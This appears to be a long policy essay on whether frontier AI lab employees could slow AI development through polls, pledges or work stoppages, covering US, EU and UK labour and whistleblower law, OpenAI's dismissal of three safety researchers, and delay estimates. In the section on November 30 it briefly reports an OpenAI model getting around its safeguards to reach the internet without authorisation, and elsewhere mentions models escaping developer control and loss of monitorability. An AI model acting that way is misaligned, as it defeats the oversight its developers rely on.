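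The poll could also find that hardly anyone would stop. Executives would quote the figure to legislators, and staff who had been waiting for others would give up. Organisers might still prefer to learn this from a poll rather than from a pledge that failed in public with people's names in escrow. They could then reasonably ask for a smaller commitment, such as refusing to work on one model.

The most likely result may be less clear than either of these. Perhaps 15 percent of staff would answer, most of them worried. Organisers would quote the percentage who wanted a delay, and the company would reply that 85 percent of its staff hadn't bothered to respond. Neither figure would show the public what the workforce thinks. Publishing the full range alongside the headline figure would make both claims harder to defend.

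Employees may also answer differently if they know the results will be public. One who wants stricter regulation can say she would stop work, expecting never to have to prove it. One whose shares are about to become worth a great deal can say she isn't worried. Anonymity protects employees who misreport their views as much as those who answer truthfully.

### Who should run the poll?

Each possible pollster lacks something that another has.

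| Who runs it | Access to staff | Main reason for distrust |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Complete staff list; can give people time to answer | It employs the respondents and can choose the questions or bury the results |
| An outside group or university | No staff list, so mostly volunteers | It may be campaigning, and can't easily check who answered |
| A regulator | Could demand a staff list if the law allowed it | Staff may fear a leak, or political use of their answers |

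Anthropic's survey of 132 engineers shows that a lab can question a large group of its technical staff when it wants to. But few people would tell their employer they were willing to stop work, and the employer would decide whether anyone else saw the results. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, surveyed its staff in 2024 and found that 13 percent had witnessed bullying or harassment. That finding became public after a freedom-of-information request, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unacceptable’ levels of bullying revealed by UKRI staff survey* (2025). Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to answer such requests.

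No regulator is known to have polled AI lab staff about risk. One could model a poll on the NHS Staff Survey, in which hospital employees in England say each year whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. Each hospital trust supplies a staff list, outside contractors collect the answers, and anyone can look up each trust's results. Only about half of staff respond, and the rest could have answered either way, so the true share who feel secure could lie anywhere in a range of about 50 percentage points. But the questions stay largely the same from year to year, so a sudden fall in the share at one trust is still informative.

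Labs could adopt this division of labour without waiting for a law. The company would give a university its staff list and a written promise not to ask for individual answers. The university would write the questions with advice from employees, draw the sample, and publish the results whether or not the company liked them. METR or another outside reviewer could check the analysis, as METR did when it found the unanswered question in Anthropic's survey. A lab whose chief executive has called for slower development would find it awkward to refuse, although its lawyers might object to a public record of how many employees think its products are too dangerous to build.

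## What can employers do to participants, and what does the law protect?

Nobody seems to have launched a delay pledge at a frontier lab, so there are no examples of a company punishing people for signing one. The closest cases are two disputes at OpenAI over what worried employees could say about the company and to whom.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused. He estimated that he would lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

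Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause, but Piper then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

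OpenAI didn't have to carry out the threat for it to work. Hardly any former employees had criticised the company in public before Piper's article, and she could not easily have learned of the agreement from people who had signed it.

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the newspaper's longer investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of telling Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, about the secret designs of its models. In September, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week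 later, the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

Korbak, at least, had talked to Greenblatt as part of his job. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Greenblatt was helping with. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* lists the different reasons the three say they were given for their dismissal. Korbak was told it was the way he had communicated with METR, the lead investigator. Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access, and that she reported her mistake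 within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that safety concerns played any part in the firings. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled.

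Critics call the firings retaliation. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 29 Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

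Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the accusations "now seem to be false". He thinks OpenAI was probably angry about a leak and fired people who were near it. The reporting doesn't establish either claim. It contains no evidence that any of the three leaked a secret, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. But only OpenAI has seen the results of its investigation, and nobody can refute the accusations because the company won't specify them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, believes OpenAI has earned people's suspicion but allows that there may be legal or ethical reasons for its silence.

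He also recalls an earlier dispute in which OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

Wang had signed Pacing the Frontier and, according to the three researchers' open letter, coined the term "pacing". There is no evidence that she lost her job because of this, and OpenAI had endorsed the petition. But colleagues who don't know which rule the researchers broke can't be sure they are following it. Korbak says some of them are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

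The phone searches also matter to anyone who plans to sign a pledge on a personal device. California generally bars employers from asking to see employees' personal messages, but it makes an exception for investigations of misconduct. An investigator looking for a leak might come across a pledge.

### When is acting together protected?

Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The most important law for a pledge is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces. It protects concerted activity, which the NLRB's *Employee Rights* defines as two or more employees acting "for their mutual aid or protection regarding terms and conditions of employment".

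The law can protect employees who act together over working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore, although they belonged to no union and had made no formal demand first. NLRB's *Concerted Activity* also lists petitions and talking to the media about problems at work as protected activity. An employer may not fire, discipline or threaten people for such activity, or question them about it coercively.

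Anonymous action can qualify as protected concerted activity. NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes an urgent care clinic whose staff sent the owner an anonymous letter opposing a 10 percent pay cut. The clinic fired two employees who had written and edited it, and the Board ordered the clinic to give them back pay and offer them their jobs back. But anonymity makes a case harder to win, because an employee generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected she had taken part. A pledge that hides her name well also helps the company claim it didn't know.

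The Act excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, promote or assign work to others. The courts also exclude managers, meaning people who shape company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court put the professors of Yeshiva University in this category because they effectively ran its academic affairs. A researcher who only makes decisions about her own experiments is probably covered, but one who leads a team or decides which projects get computing power may not be.

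Alexander describes concerted activity as two or more workers doing anything "vaguely labor-activism-shaped". He is right about the number, but he doesn't mention these exclusions. They matter to his plan because the Act probably doesn't protect several of the dozen top researchers whose threat to leave would worry a lab most.

### Is human extinction a working condition?

The harder problem is that protection depends on what the employees want. In 2004 the Board ruled that the Act didn't protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were worried about the residents rather than their own working conditions. In 2007 it ruled that the Act protected school bus drivers who had written to a school committee about their pay and conditions, but not those who had raised only general concerns about safety.

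A demand that OpenAI stop training a dangerous model resembles the nurses' call. Alexander expects the argument that extinction would also worsen working conditions to fail, because the danger is no greater for employees than for everyone else. The rulings on nurses and drivers suggest he is right.

Other demands are more likely to be protected. In 1980 a federal appeals court protected a nurse who had helped write a report criticising her hospital, partly because understaffing affected the nurses' own work. Staff at a lab could make a similar argument about an overstretched safety team. Alexander also suggests demands about whistleblower protections and the automation of researchers' jobs, and both plainly concern employment. The rules on talking to outside evaluators have also concerned employment since October. The case for protecting a demand for auditing requirements, which he also suggests,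 is weaker because audits are mainly about the company's models.

Employees can also take such demands to politicians. In a 1978 case about a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage, the Supreme Court held that the Act can protect political appeals, but warned that some causes are too remote from employees' interests. A petition asking Congress to limit the automation of AI research would be safer if it mentioned the signers' jobs. If a pledge mentions only extinction, its signers will struggle to persuade the Board later that they were worried about staffing.

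### The wrong way to stop work

Employees with a protected aim can still lose protection because of how they act. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would let signers come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work. The Board has long treated this as a partial strike, in which employees draw their pay while choosing which parts of the job to do, and an employer may fire them for it. The mildest version of the pledge therefore carries the most legal risk. A full walkout is safer, though repeated short walkouts also lose protection.

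Legal protection also depends on what participants say about the company. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. In 2017 an appeals court sided with a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise against workers who wanted paid sick leave and had put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. A lab employee who announces that her company's product may kill everyone is criticising it much more harshly than these workers did.

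If a strike is lawful, the company can't fire people for joining it, but a 1938 Supreme Court ruling lets it hire permanent replacements. Strikers who are replaced remain employees, so Alexander is wrong to write that the company can fire them because their jobs are filled. Once they ask to return, the company must offer them suitable vacancies as these arise. They can insist on getting their jobs back at once only if they struck over the employer's own illegal conduct.

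Alexander thinks none of this matters much, because a lab would not dare fire dozens of frontier researchers. That may be true of dozens, but OpenAI fired three well-known researchers at once, during a national argument about its safety, and accepted the bad publicity.

### The Labor Board in late 2026

An employee who thinks her employer broke the Act can file a charge with the NLRB within six months, but she can't sue the employer herself. The agency's general counsel decides whether to prosecute. The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) notes that no court can review a decision not to prosecute.

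Crystal Carey, who used to represent employers, has been general counsel since January. The Board has had a 3–1 Republican majority since August, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican member. By tradition the Board overturns precedents only with three votes, so the Republican majority can now overturn them, as National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery* explains.

Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, lists the rulings she wants the Board to reconsider. One, Miller Plastic, made it easier for a single employee's complaint to count as concerted activity. If the Board overturned it, an employee's objection to a project in a meeting, before any colleague had joined her, would be less likely to count. Another, McLaren Macomb, bars employers from offering severance agreements with broad promises of silence. Overturning it would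 give labs more freedom to use exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones.

These are only Carey's arguments so far. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, warns clients that the precedents still apply until the Board overrules them. In the memo, Carey also tells regional offices to keep prosecuting justified cases under existing law.

The agency's legal position has also weakened. National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for July 2026* (2026) reports that two Texas courts found it unconstitutional to protect Board officials from removal by the president, though only one stopped the Board's proceedings against an employer. A federal court blocked a New York law that would have let a state agency take over when the Board couldn't act.

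Cases can take years even when nothing goes wrong. An employee fired for stopping work to delay a model due in spring 2027 might not be reinstated until 2029, too late to be much comfort.

### Whistleblower laws

Three measures deal specifically with AI.

| | Whom it protects | Whom they can tell | About what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act on the report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | In force since January 2026 |
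| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company or a public authority; the public in some cases | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | Covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Employees and contractors | Regulators, Congress or the employer | Breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill introduced in May 2025, apparently not passed |

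SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The dismissals at OpenAI show that an employee's legal protection depends heavily on whom they tell. SB 53 doesn't protect employees for talking to METR or Redwood Research, because neither is on its list. It does cover warnings to people inside the company with the authority to act. Balesni says he discussed the loss of monitorability (people's ability to follow a model's reasoning) with a board member and a senior executive. If he could show that he had been warning of a catastrophic risk and that this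 contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. Courts have had less than a year to interpret the law, and a judge might not accept that a loss of monitorability is a "specific" danger.

The EU rules are broader. An employer that punishes someone who reported a breach must prove that the punishment had nothing to do with the report. An employee can go public if authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. But many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, so for now reports about frontier labs will mostly concern their duties as makers of general-purpose models. An employee in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but she probably can't rely on European employment law if her employer fires her.

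The American bill would cover more of lab staff's concerns, since they could report a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. It would also prevent employers from making people waive these rights by contract.

### Why a signature is not a disclosure

All three measures protect people who pass on information, and stopping work isn't a disclosure. Signing a delay pledge is a promise, and telling a poll that you put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent is an opinion, so neither necessarily reveals a danger that the employer concealed. A pledge website is also the wrong recipient, because it is neither a regulator nor the employee's manager.

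Staff could get around some of this by sending a joint report. If 50 employees who manage safety risks wrote to California's attorney general about a specific danger, SB 53 could protect each of them. It would probably not cover the other signers of a company-wide pledge, such as engineers who keep the computing clusters running.

Two older California laws may help more. One forbids employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who refused to work on a training run that violated her company's framework might have a case. A pledge limited to such runs would be easier to defend legally than one that covered all capability work, but it wouldn't slow a company that followed its own framework.

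The other law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. A petition to the US government, such as Pacing the Frontier, seems to qualify as political activity. A judge is much less likely to see a work stoppage that way, even if its purpose is to get a law passed.

### What the labs promise, and who can help

In 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The company promises not to retaliate against employees who report problems in good faith, offers an anonymous hotline, and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic promised the same year not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. It had already made such agreements with some departing staff, and released them from the terms. In its safety framework, xAI promises to protect employees who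 warn government agencies about imminent threats to the public. Google DeepMind is looking to amend the contract that Sofia Liguori published.

These policies mostly cover reports, and none is known to guarantee the job of someone who refuses capability work. Each company also interprets its own policy. When OpenAI defended the October dismissals, it said it had never terminated anyone for raising concerns.

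Specific rules would give employees more to rely on than a general promise. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic employee who talks to METR therefore knows roughly what they may share. In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI for rules of this kind.

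Psst, which runs the "digital safe" for reports, also gives technology workers legal advice. Alexander recommends contacting its lawyers before complaining internally, because a company can easily guess that an employee who complained is the source of a later leak. He adds that some companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, assuming that the leaker reread it while deciding what to do. Psst also advises people who plan to resign on how to negotiate first or make their reasons heard.

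The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets employees ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. This would suit someone who isn't sure whether what she has seen is dangerous. For a pledge, staff would also need a lawyer who knows labour law, since advice on reporting a danger safely doesn't cover how to stop work safely.

### Deals between the staff of rival labs

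An agreement between Altman and Amodei to delay their next models would be highly suspect under antitrust law, because they would be competitors restricting what they sell. Alexander hopes their employees could make the deal instead, because negotiations between unions "get less antitrust scrutiny". He is right that workers have an exemption. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity, and the Supreme Court held in 1941 that a union is exempt as long as it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with non-labour groups.

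The exemption covers agreements about pay, hours and working conditions. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could probably agree to demand the same limits on automating their jobs. Alexander's own example, a joint refusal to build looped transformers, is less likely to be protected. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused full protection to a plumbers' union that had pressed a building contractor to hire only unionised subcontractors, because the restriction reached well beyond competition over wages and working conditions. An agreement about which models two companies may build has the same weakness, unless the staff can show how the design affects their work.

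A second difficulty is that management's sympathy, which would make a stoppage easier to win, could make it harder to defend in court. In 1945 the Court withdrew the exemption from a New York electricians' union that had joined with manufacturers and contractors to keep outside products off the market. Several lab executives have said they want slower development. If they quietly encouraged a staff agreement, a rival or a prosecutor could call it a disguised deal between the companies. Alexander mentions the risk that it might look like a "nod-and-wink deal between Sam and Dario".

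Losing the exemption wouldn't make the agreement automatically illegal. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that a boycott of white merchants by civil rights campaigners in Mississippi was protected political expression. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers in Washington who had stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. Researchers who gave up months of pay would have a stronger claim to protection than those lawyers. But the campaigners were mostly customers, while the researchers would be holding back the development of a product for the market. No court seems to have decided a case like theirs.

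Alexander would be excited about borderline cases anyway, because a lawsuit might not end before artificial general intelligence arrives. Alexander wouldn't be a defendant, however, which makes that position easier to take.

### Who has the most to lose

These risks would be greater for participants on H-1B visas. Under US immigration rules, a visa holder doesn't lose her visa merely by joining a strike, but if her lab fires her, she has 60 days to find a new sponsor. If she were fired on the first day of a three-month stoppage, her time would run out a month before the stoppage ended. The companies most likely to sponsor her quickly are other frontier labs, and a pledge that covered them all would forbid her to do the same work there.

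Unvested equity is often worth far more than salary. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and holds a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. Three months without pay costs her $75,000. If the company dismisses her after the first year, she also loses $3 million, or 40 times as much. A strike fund that replaced only salaries would not cover the lost equity. Under Thryv, a 2022 Board ruling, an employer that fires someone illegally must pay for all direct and foreseeable financial harm, which might include lost equity. Thryv is on Carey's list of rulings to overturn.

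British law protects staff in London from their first day in the job if they disclose that someone's health or safety is in danger. But ordinary protection against unfair dismissal starts only after two years, which will fall to six months in January 2027. Strikers are safest when a union has called the strike after a proper ballot, so people who stopped work because an online pledge had reached its trigger would have little protection.

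A British strike must also be mainly about employment. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a broadcasting union from blocking the BBC's transmission of a football final to apartheid South Africa, because the dispute was political. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Google DeepMind's staff are demanding something very similar, an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

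Employees of DeepSeek and Alibaba have the least protection. China allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, and the country's constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. The Information reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. If an engineer there joined a foreign-run pledge to hold back Chinese AI, the authorities might treat it as a matter of national security, and the engineer could face worse than losing the job. A pledge that needs signatures from every frontier lab would need some of these employees to take that risk.

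## Would collective action by staff slow AI development?

A work stoppage could slow AI development directly, because less work would get done. It could also persuade managers to slow their company down, or governments to slow the whole industry. The direct effect is the easiest to estimate and probably the smallest.

### How strong is the staff's position?

Scott Alexander's case for staff organisations, on Astral Codex Ten, depends on good AI researchers being scarce. He writes that they are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are "nearly irreplaceable", but cites no source for the figure. The figure can only be true of a small part of the workforce, and those people probably also have the most stock to lose.

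Scarcity also helps less in a short stoppage than it seems to, because a lab can wait three months for its researchers to return, whereas it would have to replace them if they left for good. Being hard to replace protects signers from dismissal, but only the fear of falling behind makes the wait painful for the lab. Amodei has said that US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so three months is long enough to worry a chief executive.

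Publicity is a weaker threat than Alexander suggests, as OpenAI's dismissals in October showed. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks companies are more afraid of their own staff. He argues that if employees conclude they work for "the bad guys", the company will find it harder to keep and hire the people it needs.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a handful of people can influence a lab by explaining why they took a job elsewhere.

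But Amodei doesn't name any of these practices or companies, and the story supports his own reasons for founding Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates praise whatever makes them look like a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want. Rivals can also copy many safety practices without losing much ground, but they would fall further behind if they copied a slower training schedule.

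Staff have unusually sympathetic managers. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But executives mean something milder by "pacing" than a delay pledge would demand. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported, and Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Staff who wanted a modest slowdown might give their executives a useful argument to put to investors, but those who wanted a three-month halt would be asking for something both men have rejected.

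### What would a lab lose?

AI now does part of the researchers' work. According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its agents produce the equivalent of more than three days of research for each day its researchers work. Neither figure measures how much work would still get done if staff stopped working.

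For a study of Anthropic published on November 5, METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential data and interviewing staff. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration but cautioned that the figure was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If the estimate is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or a little under two fifths of Anthropic's current speed.

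Much of that contribution came from AI working as a research assistant. When a researcher stops work, her AI assistants stop too, unless a colleague takes over directing them. For now, automation may therefore make each absence slow research more. This will change if AI can do important research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, but it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Under full recursive self-improvement, AI would build its own successors without human involvement, so a stoppage by human researchers would delay very little. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts this less than a year away.

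Computing power may also limit what staff can achieve. One commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggested that progress might depend more on how many resources a lab has than on its researchers, in which case a lab with enough chips could withstand a stoppage. The author replied that labs are generally thought to still need their researchers, but conceded that the researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

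METR's findings partly support the author. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so it must have come mainly from better research. But steady growth in compute may still drive much of the underlying progress.

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have shown how far progress depends on people. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

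### Three months against a rival four months behind

Suppose 30 percent of the leading lab's researchers stop capability work for 90 days while a rival 120 days behind keeps working. Assume both labs normally progress at the same speed, no other lab is close, and the leading lab returns to its old speed afterwards without making up the lost time.

The delay in days is then 90 × s × e, where s is the share of researchers who stop and e is the percentage by which progress falls for each 1 percent of researchers who stop. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, e is 1 and the delay is 90 × 0.3 × 1, or 27 days. If progress depends mostly on computing power and AI, e might be 0.25. If everyone else depends on the people who stop, e might be 2.

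| Share of researchers who stop | Delay if e = 0.25 | Delay if e = 1 | Delay if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| 30% | 7 days | 27 days | 54 days |
| 50% | 11 days | 45 days | 90 days |

The rival doesn't take the lead in any of these cases, because it starts 120 days behind and the longest delay is 90 days. With a delay of 27 days, the leading lab's advantage shrinks to 93 days. For a given turnout, the result depends almost entirely on e, and no published study seems to have measured e at a frontier lab.

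METR's study offers weak evidence that e is low. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If they were right, a twelvefold increase in researchers' output made progress only 1.9 times as fast, and losing 30 percent of researchers would delay the lab by only about a week. The evidence is weak because the twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls about the newest model, while the 1.9 is an estimate for a whole year. People may also be poor judges of their own productivity.

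The rival matters more in a longer stoppage. If everyone at the leading lab stopped for six months, the rival would catch up after four and keep going. The world's most advanced model would be delayed by four months rather than six, and the rival would have built it.

If a lab outside the pledge were only 14 days behind the leading lab, a stoppage at the leading lab alone could delay the frontier by at most 14 days. This is a good reason to require signers at every leading lab, even though staff at any one lab could then prevent the pledge from taking effect by not signing.

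The other assumptions could make the delay shorter or longer. Researchers who came back might catch up quickly by copying what rivals had published. Managers might move safety staff onto capability work to fill the gaps, which would reduce the delay and make the models more dangerous. But a few people who stopped just before a large training run might hold it up for weeks if nobody else knew how to start it.

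### Labs that carry on

Google's recent releases show that one company's restraint does little to constrain the others. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. One in six signatures on the launch-day copy of Pacing the Frontier came from Google staff, so a pledge might win some support at Google. But nothing suggests those signers could have stopped the releases.

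Chinese developers are further behind and harder for a pledge to reach. Amodei has said the leading American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. Axios reported in July that China's open-weight models were closing the gap. Once a company has released such a model, others can keep improving it regardless of what the company's staff do.

This limits how long a stoppage could usefully last, but a short one could still help. Followers also learn from leaders by reading their papers and training on their models' answers, so slowing the leaders may slow the followers too. The size of this effect is too unclear for anyone planning a pledge to count on it.

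### What happened on November 30

A company can slow itself down much more than its staff can. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. If e is 1, about 47 percent of Anthropic's researchers would have to stop work for three months to cause a six-week delay. This comparison overstates the effect of Anthropic's decision, because its researchers could continue other capability work in the meantime.

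Amodei also said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Later that day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they also proposed shared safety standards.

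Both announcements came less than a week after Axios reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The article can't have caused Anthropic's decision to delay, because the company had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, the prospectus said the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect the model from theft.

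Anthropic's employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter in large numbers in July and urged executives to slow down in September, and either action could have influenced a decision made before late October. However, Axios reported that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause as early as June 4, seven weeks before the letter. Its leaders may have needed little persuading, or staff may have persuaded them in private before the letter.

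Security incidents explain OpenAI's slowdowns better than staff pressure does. Lotz reported that in September the company delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Brockman said in an interview covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved engineers to security work. No staff campaign at a frontier lab is known to have redirected so much work.

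Amodei denied that an incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred, prompted Anthropic's delay. But the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Even if he is right that nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic, he could have been thinking of what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

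Commercial motives are also consistent with the delay. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had good reason to protect its most valuable asset from theft, and it could later present the delay to the public as a sign of responsibility. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay didn't interrupt what it was selling at the time. The shares rose on the day of the essay, but the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them.

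Regulation may also have been a motive. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. In his essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would include a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A company that expects a law has an interest in shaping it, and a voluntary 14-day wait makes Anthropic's proposal look more sincere. Reuters saw the difference between the two periods as a sign of investor pressure.

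All these explanations predict roughly what happened, and several could be true at once. The evidence that could distinguish between them, such as minutes of the meeting where Anthropic chose the delay, is private. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so Anthropic is the only source for how long the delay was. Outsiders can conclude only that staff concern was compatible with the decision and may have made it easier.

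But employees could have a clearer effect on what happens next. They can ask why their company waits 14 days when its chief executive thinks the law should require at least 60. They are also among the few people who could notice if someone called a capability project "safety research" to avoid the wait. These are much smaller demands than a three-month halt, and a manager who supports pacing would find them hard to dismiss.

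### Could staff move governments?

A stoppage that delayed a model by 27 days would still matter if it led to a law. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* relies heavily on the argument that if researchers gave up pay, politicians might take them more seriously. The delay itself wouldn't give legislators much time, since Congress seldom passes a major law in a month.

There is little evidence so far that collective action by staff slows AI development. The July letter asked Washington to support an international effort, and by late September the US and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, but nobody has shown that the letter contributed. Trump disagreed with Amodei's September call for a voluntary slowdown, The Indian Express reported, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. If the heads of these companies can't persuade him, he may not listen to their employees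 either. Congress might listen to them, especially after a change in its membership.

Staff could also influence what their company asks governments to do. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt model training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington, DC that there was an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also override much of existing state AI law.

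After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin thought the proposed change was too small and urged employees to keep objecting. In his November 30 essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law "in most areas". It isn't clear how much employees contributed to this shift, but the company's lobbying is a promising target for them. Changing a draft bill doesn't delay a product or help a rival, so managers have less reason to resist.

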